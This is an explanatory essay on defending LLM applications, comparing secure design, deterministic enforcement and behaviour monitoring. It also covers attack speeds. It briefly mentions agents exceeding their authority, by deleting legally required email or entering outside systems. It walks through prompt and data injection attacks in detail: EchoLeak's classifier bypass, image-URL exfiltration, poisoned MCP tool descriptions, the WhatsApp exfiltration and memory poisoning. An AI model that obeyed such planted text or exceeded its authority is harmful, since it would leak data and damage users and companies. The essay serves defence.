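# Runtime monitoring versus secure design as defences for LLM-based applications

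## What do secure design and runtime monitoring each mean?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. Companies usually put it inside other software, which sends the model text (the prompt) and uses the answer, for example by showing it to a customer or storing it in a database. An LLM application consists of the model, the code around it, and the passwords and services that the code can reach.

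Secure design means making choices before deployment that limit what an LLM application can do even if an attacker deceives its model. Runtime monitoring, or more exactly behaviour monitoring, means observing the application while it runs and judging, with some error rate, whether its inputs, outputs and actions indicate an attack. Deterministic enforcement falls between the two. It uses ordinary code to check each action against a fixed rule and block what the rule forbids, without relying on a model's judgement. People sometimes class it as design and sometimes as monitoring, which causes a fair amount of the disagreement over the two approaches.

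### Agents, harnesses and tool calls

The choice of defence matters most for agents, LLM applications in which the model chooses actions and carries them out. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, define such a system as one that receives a goal from a person, splits it into sub-tasks, acts through tools, observes the results and repeats until it finishes. They add that human oversight happens much less often than the actions do. Most actions therefore take effect before anybody has looked at them.

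A model can only produce text, so a second program, the harness, does the acting. It assembles the prompt and sends it to the model. If the reply contains a tool call (a request to run a named function, such as a database query, with particular arguments), the harness runs the function, adds the result to the text so far and sends the longer text back. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write one turn of this loop as

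$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, \mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}, M_t)$$

Here the model *f* produces the action *a* at step *t* from the user's request *p*, the record Tr of all earlier actions and their results, and any memory *M* the agent keeps between sessions. Because all three go into the same function, anyone who can write to a tool's results or the memory has some influence over what the agent does next.

### One request, step by step

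Suppose a user tells a company's email assistant to send Bob the document he asked for in the last meeting. The model first calls a tool to get the meeting notes, and the harness adds them to the text the model reads. According to the notes, Bob wanted the third-quarter budget. The model then makes one call to search the file store for it, another to look up Bob's address, and a final one to send the email with the file attached.

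The assistant got the file name and the address from material it read during the task, not from the user. Being able to use such material makes the assistant useful but also vulnerable. Suppose the notes are in a shared document that someone from outside the company, who attended the meeting, can still edit. The outsider adds an instruction for any assistant that reads the notes to send Bob's documents to a new address that the outsider controls. If the model follows the instruction, the assistant emails the budget to the outsider, and the user sees only a confirmation that the email was sent.

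The added line is a prompt injection, meaning text that makes a model depart from what its developer or user intended. An injection is direct when the attacker types it to the model, and indirect when it arrives in content that the agent reads, as it does here. The outsider could instead change the notes so that Bob appears to have asked for the salary list. The assistant would then do what its user asked and send Bob a file he should not see. This is data injection, in which false data, without any planted instruction, leads the agent to a harmful action that looks like part of its task.

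### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

The name dates from 2022. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed it after Riley Goodside had shown how easily an early OpenAI model lost track of its task. Goodside told GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was itself an order to ignore the directions above and output a taunt, and GPT-3 output the taunt. He then lengthened the prompt with a warning that the text might contain directions designed to trick the model, and the taunt came out again. (Willison later credited another Twitter user with coining the phrase four months before him.)

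Willison saw a parallel with SQL injection, an old attack on databases. SQL is the language in which programs put queries to a database, and a careless program builds its query by gluing the user's input into the middle of a command:

`select * from users where username = '` + input + `'`

An attacker who enters `'; drop table users;` as a username closes the quotation mark early and adds a second command, which deletes the table. To prevent this, the program can use a parameterised query, sending `select * from users where username = ?` and supplying the username separately. The database fixes the structure of the command before it fills in the value, so it can never treat the value as a command.

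Willison hoped language models could have a similar arrangement, with one slot for instructions and another for data. One of OpenAI's models already accepted separate "instruction" and "input" fields, but injections in the input field still worked. In April 2023 he added a note to his post calling the idea extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of language models.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 piece by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why language models lack the boundary between instructions and data that databases have. He wrote it because he kept meeting experienced security people who thought the two attacks were the same kind of thing. A database engine carries out instructions and stores data or uses it in queries, so engineers can enforce a boundary between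 them. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from a sequence of tokens. Developers can put markers around untrusted text or train the model to give it less weight, and David C accepts that such measures make attacks harder. But the markers are also tokens, and training only shifts probabilities, so neither creates a boundary.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that the separation between instructions and data has to come from outside the model. SQL has a grammar that a parser can use to tell code from data, but English has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. They cite measurements by Zverev and colleagues, who found that current models keep no usable separation between instructions and data and that neither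 prompting nor fine-tuning reliably produces one. CaMeL is a system that provides the separation from outside, by tracking where each value came from and checking it before a tool runs. Their conclusion seems right as engineering advice for today's models, but it doesn't prove that every possible model would need outside help. David C makes a more cautious claim, that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has.

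People often tell Willison that no security measure is perfect, so one that stops 99% of injections is still worth having. Willison (2025) rejects the premise, because parameterised queries protect him completely against SQL injection. His case is strong for a single query written correctly, but whole industries were slow to protect themselves. According to David C, SQL injection was first described in the 1990s, yet attacks peaked only around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had dealt with the risk. A decade of breaches led to better defaults, and the attack is now rare. David C worries that companies are repeating this pattern by adding language models to most of their software, this time without an equivalent of the parameterised query.

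He advises thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into using them on their behalf. The email assistant is one because it can open files that the outsider cannot. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but if nobody can fully repair this one, it is useful for a designer to ask what would happen if the attacker had direct access to the assistant's tools, and whether the company could accept the result.

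### Three defences for the same email

With secure design, the company settles that question before anyone switches the assistant on. For example, it could give the assistant a mail account that cannot deliver to addresses outside the company. Even if the altered notes then deceive the model completely, it cannot send the budget outside the company, and this protection does not depend on recognising the attack. However, the assistant can never write to a client, and the restriction does not stop it from sending the salary list to a colleague.

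With deterministic enforcement, the assistant can still email outsiders, but code between the model and the mail server checks each recipient against a rule before sending the email. The rule might be that the address must match the company directory's entry for the person the user named. The outsider's new address fails this check, so the code blocks the email. The result doesn't depend on why the model chose the address, and it is always the same for the same call. The protection is only as good as the rule and the data it uses. If outsiders can edit the directory as well as the notes, the check is worthless. The salary list also gets through again, because Bob's address is correct, unless someone has written another rule about files. More elaborate rules use information-flow labels, which are tags that record how trustworthy the source of each piece of data is.

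Behaviour monitoring uses a detector instead of a rule about recipients. The detector, which may be a classifier, a second language model or a statistical test, examines the request, the notes and the proposed email, and estimates whether something is wrong. It might flag a sentence in the notes that addresses an assistant, or a budget file going to an address that has never received one. A detector can catch things nobody thought to forbid, possibly including the salary list. But it can also delay an honest email when Bob really has changed his address, and it can miss an attack that resembles ordinary office email.

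Some of those errors come from the problem itself rather than from poor detectors. Siu and colleagues point out that the same action can be legitimate in one context and a violation in another. The same order to delete a particular file may be routine clean-up or sabotage, depending on who gave it and why. A detector that checks only the wording cannot tell the two apart. It also needs to determine which of the agent's inputs led to the action, where that input came from and whether the action serves the user's aim. Siu and colleagues note that a model's execution does not make this information explicit, so any real detector has to infer it.

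Researchers who compare these defences usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, and utility, which is the share of legitimate tasks the agent still completes with the defence switched on. Either figure alone can mislead. For example, an assistant that never sends email can't be tricked into sending one, but it also can't complete legitimate tasks that require email. Many of the published figures come from AgentDojo, a test set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks with injections planted in the data. Its attacks are fixed in advance, and Narisetty and colleagues warn that a good score against fixed attacks is weak evidence of how a defence will perform against an adaptive attack, which someone devises with knowledge of the defence and revises until it works.

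### Why "runtime security" covers two different things

The recipient check and the detector are both called runtime security because they act at the same point, after the model outputs a request to send the email and before the harness sends it. Either can block the email, and the log entry would look much the same in both cases.

Older terminology adds to the confusion, because a "reference monitor" in computer security enforces rules rather than watching for odd behaviour. David C classes deterministic safeguards as secure design and treats monitoring separately, for which he recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool use so that staff can spot suspicious activity. The same recipient check is therefore secure design in his guidance but runtime security in the looser usage. Some systems combine elements of both, such as RTBAS, which Narisetty and colleagues describe as controlling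 tool calls through information-flow labels but leaving part of the screening to a language model.

A workable test is whether someone who has read the rule and can see the data it refers to could predict its verdict on a given email. They could do this for the directory check, but they would have to run a detector to find out its verdict.

### Where the ideas come from

All three defences are much older than language models. The reference monitor comes from Anderson's (1972) *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The usual defence at the time was a barrier around the machine. Anderson argued that a barrier is no help against a malicious user who already has legitimate access, and that the system must instead check every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs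 against a list of what its user may do. He required the checking mechanism to be tamper-proof, to run on every reference, and to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson found that a commercial system of the day, the Honeywell 635 with its GCOS III operating system, did not meet these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended this check whenever the operating system was acting on the user's behalf, so the mechanism did not always run. Counting the operating system as part of the mechanism would not have helped, because GCOS III had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. The email assistant can fail in the same ways. A check on the send function achieves little if the assistant can also run arbitrary commands, which gives it another route to the network. A language model acting as the judge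 is far too large to test completely. Anderson also thought a system was unlikely to be made secure later if its designers had not planned for security from the start.

Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed eight design principles, several of which agent developers still rely on. Levchenko's lecture slides, *Principles* (2017), reproduce the original wording. Least privilege means that every program should run with the smallest set of privileges its job requires, which is why an agent might be given a mail account that cannot exchange messages with outside addresses. Complete mediation means that every access must be checked, as Anderson also required. Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small and simple, because ordinary use will not reveal unwanted access paths.

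The principle of fail-safe defaults, which is to base decisions "on permission rather than exclusion", bears most directly on the choice between rules and detectors. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that when a designer makes a mistake, a mechanism that lists what it allows will tend to refuse something legitimate, and somebody soon complains, while one that lists what it forbids tends to let something through, perhaps without anyone noticing. David C similarly objects to filters that search for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an injection in endless ways.

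Saltzer and Schroeder also considered "compromise recording", in which a system logs a break-in that it has not prevented. They were sceptical of it, as *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder’s 1975 Design Principles* discusses. Their doubts were an early form of the current argument over monitoring.

The founding text for monitoring is Dorothy Denning's 1987 paper *An Intrusion-Detection Model*. Denning observed that most existing systems had flaws, that their owners could not easily replace them, and that even well-built systems were open to abuse by insiders. She hypothesised that someone exploiting a flaw would use the system abnormally. In her model, software uses the system's records to build a statistical profile of how each user normally behaves, and reports departures from it. The software needs no prior knowledge of the particular flaw, but the attack has to look unusual,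 and an email sending Bob the document he apparently asked for might not.

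## Who attacks an LLM application, and by what route?

Most research on agent security focuses on an outsider who edits text the assistant will read, such as meeting notes. A company that runs an email assistant could also be attacked by the developers of the assistant's add-ons, by anyone who finds a bug in the code around the model, or by its own staff. The assistant can also do damage without an attacker. A defence that works well against one of these threats may do nothing about another, because the threats differ in what a designer can prevent in advance and in how much evidence they leave for a monitor.

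### The standard threat model and where it breaks

A threat model sets out what the defender wants to protect and what the attacker can do. Narisetty and colleagues describe the one now standard in research on agents. The defender wants to protect the integrity of actions with consequences, such as payments, and the confidentiality of any data the agent can reach. The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and whatever the user types are trusted. Everything else is untrusted, including web pages, emails, files, tool results, stored memory and the output of other agents. The attacker controls at least one of these untrusted sources, knows how the system and its defences work, and can keep revising the attack. The attacker cannot change the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) or the code that enforces the rules.

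In Siu and colleagues' threat model, by contrast, the attacker may be the person typing the prompt, but typically does not know the exact security policies. Whether the user can be the attacker matters when comparing test results, because a defence designed for honest users offers no protection against a dishonest one.

The assumption about users can fail even when the user is honest. A user might copy a paragraph from a stranger's email into the chat and ask the assistant to deal with it. A system that labels data by its source will mark the stranger's words as trusted because they arrived in the user's message, and every later check will rely on that label. Narisetty and colleagues, who credit Willison with spotting this problem, found that all the systems they surveyed were vague about how to assign the first label. They expect real deployments to fail at this step.

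They also describe tasks that do not fit the model. A user might ask the assistant to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add it to the calendar. The assistant can only do this if the untrusted text influences its action. Current systems ask the user to approve the action, but an attacker can deceive the user, and approval requests wear down the user's attention. In other cases the harm is only text, such as a misleading summary of a poisoned document, so there is no action to block.

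### Instructions planted in content

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker controls only some of the content the agent reads. Attackers usually want to steal data, but may also want the agent to delete files or run a command. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, notes that the attack may not need user input.

Siu and colleagues define an attack as occurring when the agent follows instructions from a source with no authority to give them and the resulting action does not serve the user's aim. The second condition is needed because ordinary correspondence is full of instructions. If Bob writes "please send the budget by Friday", an assistant that drafts a reply with the budget attached may be doing exactly what the user wants.

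A monitor can examine planted text and the action that follows, but the text's wording alone is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. In *CARI*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents that use another team's service after an attacker has compromised it. They put identical hostile text in a static debugging file, in a log, and in an error message that the agent's own action triggered. With GPT-5.4-mini, the attack success rate was 8.9% for the file, 35.6% for the log and 93.3% for the error message. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 2.2%, 57.8% and 97.8%. Coding agents can't simply ignore error messages, because responding to them is a large part of programming.

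A designer knows what the agent can read and do, even without seeing the attacker's text in advance. That is enough to apply the rule in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), which warns against combining in one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The email assistant has all three, because it can open the company's files, reads notes that an outsider can edit, and sends email. Removing any one of them prevents the theft.

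The third, a way to send data out, is hard to remove because Willison counts any web request as one, including a request that loads an image or a link that the user might click. An assistant whose mail account cannot reach outsiders could still leak the budget if its answers can contain images. The attacker uses injected text to instruct the model to include an image from the attacker's server, with the stolen data in the image's address. When the user's browser requests the image, it sends the data to that server.

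Willison lists well over a dozen products in which researchers found this kind of theft between 2023 and 2025. The vendors fixed nearly all of them promptly, usually by blocking the channel through which data could leave. He is more worried about users who combine tools from different suppliers, because no vendor can fix a combination that the user put together. His rule covers only theft. An injected instruction to delete the user's files can work without private data or a channel for sending it out.

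#### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using material it retrieves from a company's emails, OneDrive files, SharePoint documents and Teams conversations, as United Nations University's *The silent threat lurking in Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains. An outsider can add to that material by sending an email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, reported that he and his colleagues at Aim Labs had used this route to get data out of Copilot without the victim having to click on anything. Aim Labs calls the technique an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text from outside leads the model to use data that the text's sender has no right to see.

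*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral) describes an attack on Microsoft's Copilot that needed only one crafted email and no login. The email got past Microsoft's injection classifier, and the attack then got around the redaction of links in Copilot's output. Willison (2025) recognised his trifecta in the attack, because the email's instructions led Copilot to fetch private data and put it into a web address.

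The classifier is behaviour monitoring and link redaction is closer to deterministic enforcement, so EchoLeak is evidence against weak versions of both. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025 and that Microsoft finished the patch in May. RedGem's *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports no evidence that anyone had exploited it maliciously.

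A similar flaw turned up in Superhuman, an email product, in January 2026. Its developers had limited the domains it could load images from but allowed docs.google.com. Willison points out that Google Forms uses the same domain and stores data sent in a URL, so an attacker could use it to collect stolen data.

### False data that looks trustworthy

In a data injection attack, such as the altered notes about the salary list, the attacker again controls only some of the content. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies a more technical version, in which the attacker's text passes for data that a trusted program produced.

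An email reaches the model as a record with named fields. The mail service fills in the sender's address, which the attacker cannot choose, while the attacker writes the body. In one example, the body contains the punctuation that would end the record, followed by what looks like a second email from alice@gmail.com. The mail program treats all of this as the body of one email, but the model interprets it as two emails, the second from Alice.

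Choi and colleagues describe the difference from instruction injection formally. Let *I* be the instructions, $D_T$ the trusted data, $D_U$ the untrusted data and $D_A$ the attacker's addition, and let ‖ mean that one piece of text sits inside another. A successful instruction injection gives

$$LLM(I, (D_T, D_U \| D_A)) \approx LLM(I \| D_A, (D_T, D_U))$$

and a successful data injection gives

$$LLM(I, (D_T, D_U \| D_A)) \approx LLM(I, (D_T \| D_A, D_U))$$

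The left-hand sides of the two equations are identical because in both cases the attacker can write only to untrusted data. In the first case, the model behaves almost as if the attacker's addition were part of its instructions, and in the second, almost as if it were part of the trusted data. A defence that keeps data out of the instructions addresses only the first case. In tests, some defences that stopped nearly all planted instructions let through up to half of the data injections.

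Programmers traditionally deal with stray punctuation by "escaping" it, or marking it so that a parser treats it as ordinary text. This protects a database because its parser follows exact rules, but Choi and colleagues found that models often misread even escaped punctuation as the end of a field. They exploited this to make browser agents click on elements the attacker chose. They also forged a comment from a project's maintainer to make coding agents run commands, and forged a tool's response to make them merge code without reviewing it. The affected products included Claude in Chrome, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged the reports.

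A designer can identify which fields outsiders can write to and have ordinary code take the sender's address directly from the mail service. A monitor has much less evidence to use, since there may be no suspicious instruction to detect.

### Poisoned tools, packages and memory

Choi and colleagues assume that the tools themselves can be trusted. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets users connect an agent to servers from different suppliers. Each tool comes with a description of what it does, which the harness adds to the model's prompt, so whoever writes the description can address the model directly.

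Willison gives the example of a tool that adds two numbers but also takes a text field called "sidenote". The attacker uses the tool's description to tell the model to read a private file, copy the contents into that field and not mention this to the user. The attacker can also delay the theft until a particular moment. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes a tool that sends the attacker the whole conversation once the user types an ordinary phrase such as "thank you".

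#### The WhatsApp case

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) documents an attack on an agent in Cursor, a code editor. Invariant sells guardrails for agents, so it had a commercial interest in the result, but it published the full text of the attack. Its researchers connected the agent to a genuine WhatsApp server and to a second server that they controlled. The second server first offered a fact-of-the-day tool with a harmless description for the user to approve. The next time it started, it replaced that description with one that told the model to redirect any WhatsApp message to a certain phone number and include the user's recent chats. The pretext was that the number belonged to a proxy that would use the chats to confirm the user's identity. The agent sent the chat history to that number through WhatsApp itself.

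The fact tool's description was already in the prompt, so the attack worked without the agent calling the tool, and isolating the malicious server's code would not have stopped it. Cursor asked the user to confirm the message, but the confirmation box appeared to show only an unfamiliar number and the word "Hi". The stolen chats came after a long run of spaces, so the user would have to scroll right to see them.

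Fairly simple rules would have stopped this attack. The harness could block a tool whose description had changed since the user approved it, or check that the recipient was the person the user had named. A monitor would need to read tool descriptions as well as messages, and detect changes to the descriptions.

Two days later the researchers added a version that required no malicious server. They sent the victim a WhatsApp message that began with characters imitating the end of a message record, much like the forged email above, and continued with similar instructions. They found this version harder to get working, and it leaked the victim's contacts rather than the chats.

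#### Project files and memory

Coding agents also trust the settings files in a software project. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes a flaw in Claude Code, since patched, that let a hidden setting run an attacker's command as soon as the agent opened the project, before the developer could look at the file. A designer can require approval before such files take effect, while a monitor may find only a command that looks like part of the agent's normal start-up.

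An attacker can use an agent's stored memory to prepare an attack before it takes effect. Check Point's researchers sent a series of ordinary Discord messages to an agent built on OpenClaw, from an account with no special privileges. The agent gradually filled its long-term memory with notes that it trusted, until it ranked the sender's requests above its own rules. It then ran a fake system update that gave the researchers control of the machine, although it had refused the same command before its memory changed. A monitor that examined only the last conversation would have missed most of the attack. A designer could prevent the attack by not letting strangers' messages write to memory, but the assistant would then remember less.

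Companies already use the milder form. According to Check Point Research, Microsoft found 50 cases in which 31 companies had hidden instructions in "Summarize with AI" links. Clicking such a link once left a lasting note in the assistant's memory that the company was a trusted source.

### Ordinary flaws in the surrounding code

Some attackers don't need to deceive the model, because they send requests directly to badly protected software around it, hoping to get credentials, files or control of the machine. One connector that lets agents use WhatsApp accepted requests without authentication before version 0.2.1. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-46555* (2026), this allowed a caller to send messages and extract arbitrary files. Check Point noted in a bulletin that LiteLLM, a gateway through which companies route their requests to models, had an SQL injection flaw in the code that checks access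 keys. Langflow and Marimo, two developer tools covered in a later section, had similar flaws.

Such weaknesses seem to be common. Check Point Research found security weaknesses in 40% of the 10,000 MCP servers it reviewed. It also cites a flaw in Ollama, a program for running models, that left roughly 300,000 servers leaking prompts and keys. The 40% figure does not show how many of the weaknesses an attacker could use.

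The attacker's request never passes through the harness here, so neither the recipient check nor the injection detector meets Anderson's requirement to run on every reference. Designers can use the usual remedies, such as requiring a login and keeping services off the public internet. Monitoring can help, but it has to cover network traffic and server logs as well as prompts.

### Malicious and careless users

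A malicious user controls the prompt, which the standard threat model treats as trusted. They may want other people's data, the developer's hidden instructions, or an answer that the model ought to refuse. Willison calls seeking such an answer jailbreaking and distinguishes it from prompt injection. He complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection as a problem of embarrassing output, which they consider the model vendor's concern.

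The best protection for data is to give the assistant no more access than its current user has. A user who tricks it can then reach only data they could already open themselves. This does not prevent forbidden answers, which the model can produce without any tools. The case for monitoring is stronger there, because the monitor has the user's exact words and the operator can link repeated attempts to one account.

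Careless users are probably a more frequent problem. Check Point Research reports that high-risk prompts, which could expose sensitive data, rose from 2% to 4% of prompts over a year, and that organisations used an average of ten AI applications a month, many without approval. Neither secure design nor monitoring can do much about an application the company doesn't know its staff are using. Developers can also carelessly publish credentials. Claude Code stores the commands a developer has approved in a local settings file, which Check Point found in 428 of about 46,500 published software packages. Roughly one in 13 of those files contained working credentials.

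### An agent that exceeds its authority

Suppose a user asks the email assistant to clear out old messages, and it deletes correspondence that the company must keep for a court case. The request came from the right person, and nobody had planted a malicious instruction. In Siu and colleagues' terms, the source was authorised but the action did not serve the objective. They also warn that individually safe actions can add up to a violation. In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing went further and entered outside organisations' systems. The section on behaviour monitoring describes these incidents.

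There is no hostile text for a filter to detect in this case, so a monitor must compare the agent's actions with what the user wanted. Limits on access still work, because an assistant that can archive messages but not delete them cannot destroy the correspondence.

### How common are injections in the wild?

EchoLeak and the WhatsApp attack were researchers' demonstrations. To find out what real attackers do, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots each contain two to three billion web pages, and published the results in April 2026. Its researchers first looked for typical phrases, such as "if you are an AI". Most of the matches were harmless, often articles about prompt injection, so the researchers then had Gemini, Google's model, judge the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it was out of place, and people reviewed the results.

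Many of the genuine injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or requests that AI systems stay away. A small number were attempts to steal data, and some were instructions for the reader's assistant to delete all files on the machine. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no count of the pages involved. Few of the attacks were sophisticated, and many looked like experiments by individual site owners. The search would have missed injections with unusual wording, and the archive leaves out most social media.

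Check Point Research cites another study, a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found about 15,300 injections, roughly one per 78,000 addresses. About 70% were in parts of the page that human visitors never see.

Check Point's own figures are more alarming. Its detections of long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, approaching 1% of observed prompts in May, while detections of short ones stayed roughly level. Long prompts often contain web pages or documents, so the company reads the rise as a sign of indirect injection. Check Point says the figures come from its own security product, and because it sells detection, it benefits if customers find them worrying. Its chart shows median detection rates for long and short prompts separately, which suggests that the 1% applies to long prompts rather than to all traffic. Some detections may also be false alarms.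 If the product wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in 200, such errors would account for about half of a 1% rate.

The two sets of figures are compatible because one covers public web pages and the other covers what customers' applications receive. Both suggest that attempts are rising, though neither measures how many succeeded. Google's study also suggests that most attempts on the web are still crude.

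### The six threats compared

| Threat | What the attacker controls | What they want | What a designer can do beforehand | What a monitor has to go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | Some content that the agent reads | Stolen data or a harmful action | Separate private data, untrusted content and ways to send data out | The planted text and an action that doesn't fit the task |
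| Data injection | Some content that the agent reads | A harmful action within the user's task | Take senders and other key facts from a source outsiders can't edit | Very little, because the action looks normal |
| Poisoned tools, packages and memory | A tool's description, a project file or stored notes | Lasting influence over the agent | Require fresh approval for changes; restrict who can write to memory | Changed descriptions and memory entries, possibly long before the harm |
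| Ordinary software flaws | Requests to exposed software | Credentials, files or control of a machine | Require logins, patch and limit network access | Network traffic and server logs; often nothing in the prompts |
| Malicious or careless user | The prompt itself | Others' data or forbidden answers; a careless user wants no harm | Limit the agent to the user's own access | The user's words and repeated attempts, but only in approved applications |
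| Agent exceeding its authority | Nothing, as there is no attacker | Not applicable | Withhold access that the task doesn't need | The agent's actions, with no hostile text |

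## Have AI agents made vulnerabilities faster to exploit?

Attackers now exploit some software flaws within hours of disclosure. Most of the recorded acceleration came before attackers had capable AI agents, although agents often get the blame. Stronger evidence shows that agents help intruders who have already broken in, though much of it comes from one company.

How soon attackers exploit a flaw after its disclosure is a separate question from how fast an intruder moves once inside a network, or how fast a hijacked agent can do harm with access it already has. Patching sooner protects a company against attacks on known flaws, but it doesn't slow an intruder who is already inside or stop an agent from obeying a planted instruction.

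### Why the average time to exploit is now negative

The best-known figures come from Mandiant, a Google-owned incident-response company, which measures the average time between the release of a patch and the first exploitation it knows of. The average was 63 days in 2018–19. Duo's *Attackers are getting faster at exploiting flaws* gives 44 days for 2020 to early 2021 and 32 days for 2021–22, and SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant* gives 5 days for 2023. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives -1 day for 2024 and an estimated -7 days for 2025.

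An average below zero sounds impossible until one looks at what goes into it. Some flaws are zero-days, which attackers exploit before a patch exists, so their time to exploit is negative. Others are n-days, which attackers first exploit after the patch is out. If *z* is the share of zero-days, the average is

$$\bar{t} = z\,\bar{t}_{\text{zero}} + (1-z)\,\bar{t}_{\text{n}}$$

An average time to exploit that combines zero-days and n-days can't show whether attackers have become quicker at turning a patch into an exploit, which is the skill people usually have in mind when they worry about AI. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that of the 138 exploited flaws from 2023 that Mandiant analysed, 97 (70%) were zero-days and 41 were n-days. If, hypothetically, attackers exploited zero-days 16 days before the patch on average and n-days 14 days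 after it, the overall average with that split would be -7 days. If they then took twice as long to exploit n-days, 28 days, but started on zero-days 22 days before the patch, the average would still be -7.

For zero-days, the average also becomes more negative when a vendor takes longer to release a patch or investigators trace an attack further back, even if attackers are no faster. In September 2025, for example, criminals sent extortion emails to users of Oracle's E-Business Suite, and Mandiant then found evidence that the exploitation had begun by August. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, takes the -7 to mean that exploitation routinely happens before a patch is out. The high share of zero-days in the 2023 data supports that claim better than the average does.

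A growing number of zero-days does not seem to explain the latest fall. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), writing for Google's threat intelligence group, counted 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. Zero-days may still have grown as a share of all exploited flaws, since these counts leave out n-days.

Some of the earlier decline probably happened because attackers got faster at exploiting patched flaws. The share of zero-days barely moved, from 61% to 62%, when the average fell from 44 to 32 days, so a shift towards zero-days can't explain that drop. But the drop came in 2021 and 2022. The average has fallen by 70 days since 2018–19, and 58 days of that decline had happened by 2023.

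### Counting from publication instead

VulnCheck, a company that sells information about exploits, measures time to exploitation from the day a flaw is published in the CVE list, the standard catalogue of software vulnerabilities. *2025 Q1 Trends in Vulnerability Exploitation* (Garrity, 2025) uses VulnCheck's data on 159 flaws first reported as exploited in early 2025. For 28.3% of them, or about 45, evidence of exploitation appeared within a day of publication. Websites often credit this figure to Mandiant and present it as the share of all vulnerabilities that attackers exploit within 24 hours, but it excludes the far larger number of flaws that nobody is known to have exploited.

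Later figures don't show a steady rise. Of the flaws that attackers exploited, the share exploited by about the day of publication was 23.6% in 2024 and 32.1% in the first half of 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Third of Exploited Vulnerabilities Weaponized Within a Day of Disclosure*. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports 28.93% for the whole of 2025 and 23.43% for the first half of 2026, about the same as in 2024.

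The strongest sign of recent acceleration in VulnCheck's data is the fall in the median time from publication to known exploitation, from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. However, the median depends partly on how many old flaws appear in the data for a given period. It is also based on when evidence of exploitation emerges, which can be well after the attack.

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) breaks down the 495 flaws behind that median. Evidence of exploitation appeared before publication or within a day of it for 116 flaws, later in the first month for 75, and after more than a month for 304, including 55 that were over four years old. Patching speed mattered most clearly for the 75, since a company that patched them on the first day would probably have been safe, while one on a monthly schedule might not have been.

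### Three flaws in LLM-application software

Sysdig, a cloud security company, has reported the shortest exploitation times for LLM-application software. It sets up decoy servers, known as honeypots, soon after a new advisory (a public notice of a flaw) and records who attacks them.

Langflow is an open-source tool for building agents by drag and drop. One of its web addresses let visitors build public workflows without logging in and ran any Python code they supplied. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) dates the first attack to 18 March 2026, about 20 hours after the advisory appeared on GitHub. The first requests came from nuclei, a widely used scanning program, probably with a privately written template for this flaw. Within hours, other attackers were searching the decoys for passwords and keys. When SC Media asked whether the attackers might have been security researchers, Michael Clark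 of Sysdig replied that they had downloaded further malicious software, which researchers don't typically do.

Marimo, a notebook program in which data scientists write and run Python, had a flaw that was exploited 9 hours and 41 minutes after it was disclosed. Its developers had left the login check off the connection that opens a command line, so anyone who connected could run commands. Sysdig's *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026) describes an attack on a decoy, in which the attacker ran a short script to confirm the flaw, disconnected, and came back two minutes later to look around. In a later session, the same attacker took the decoy's credentials in under three minutes. The flaw had no CVE number yet, so companies that scan only for numbered flaws would have missed it.

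LMDeploy serves models that can read images as well as text. It fetched any image address a user sent, without checking whether the address belonged to the company's private network. The attacker used this to request cloud credentials and then probe for databases, all within eight minutes. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reports that the attack came 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory appeared in GitHub's main listing. The advisory had already been in LMDeploy's own repository for three days, so the attack came about 84 hours after it was first published. Sysdig counts from the later date because repository advisories are hard to search for. That is reasonable for defenders, but an attacker watching the repository would have had the extra three days.

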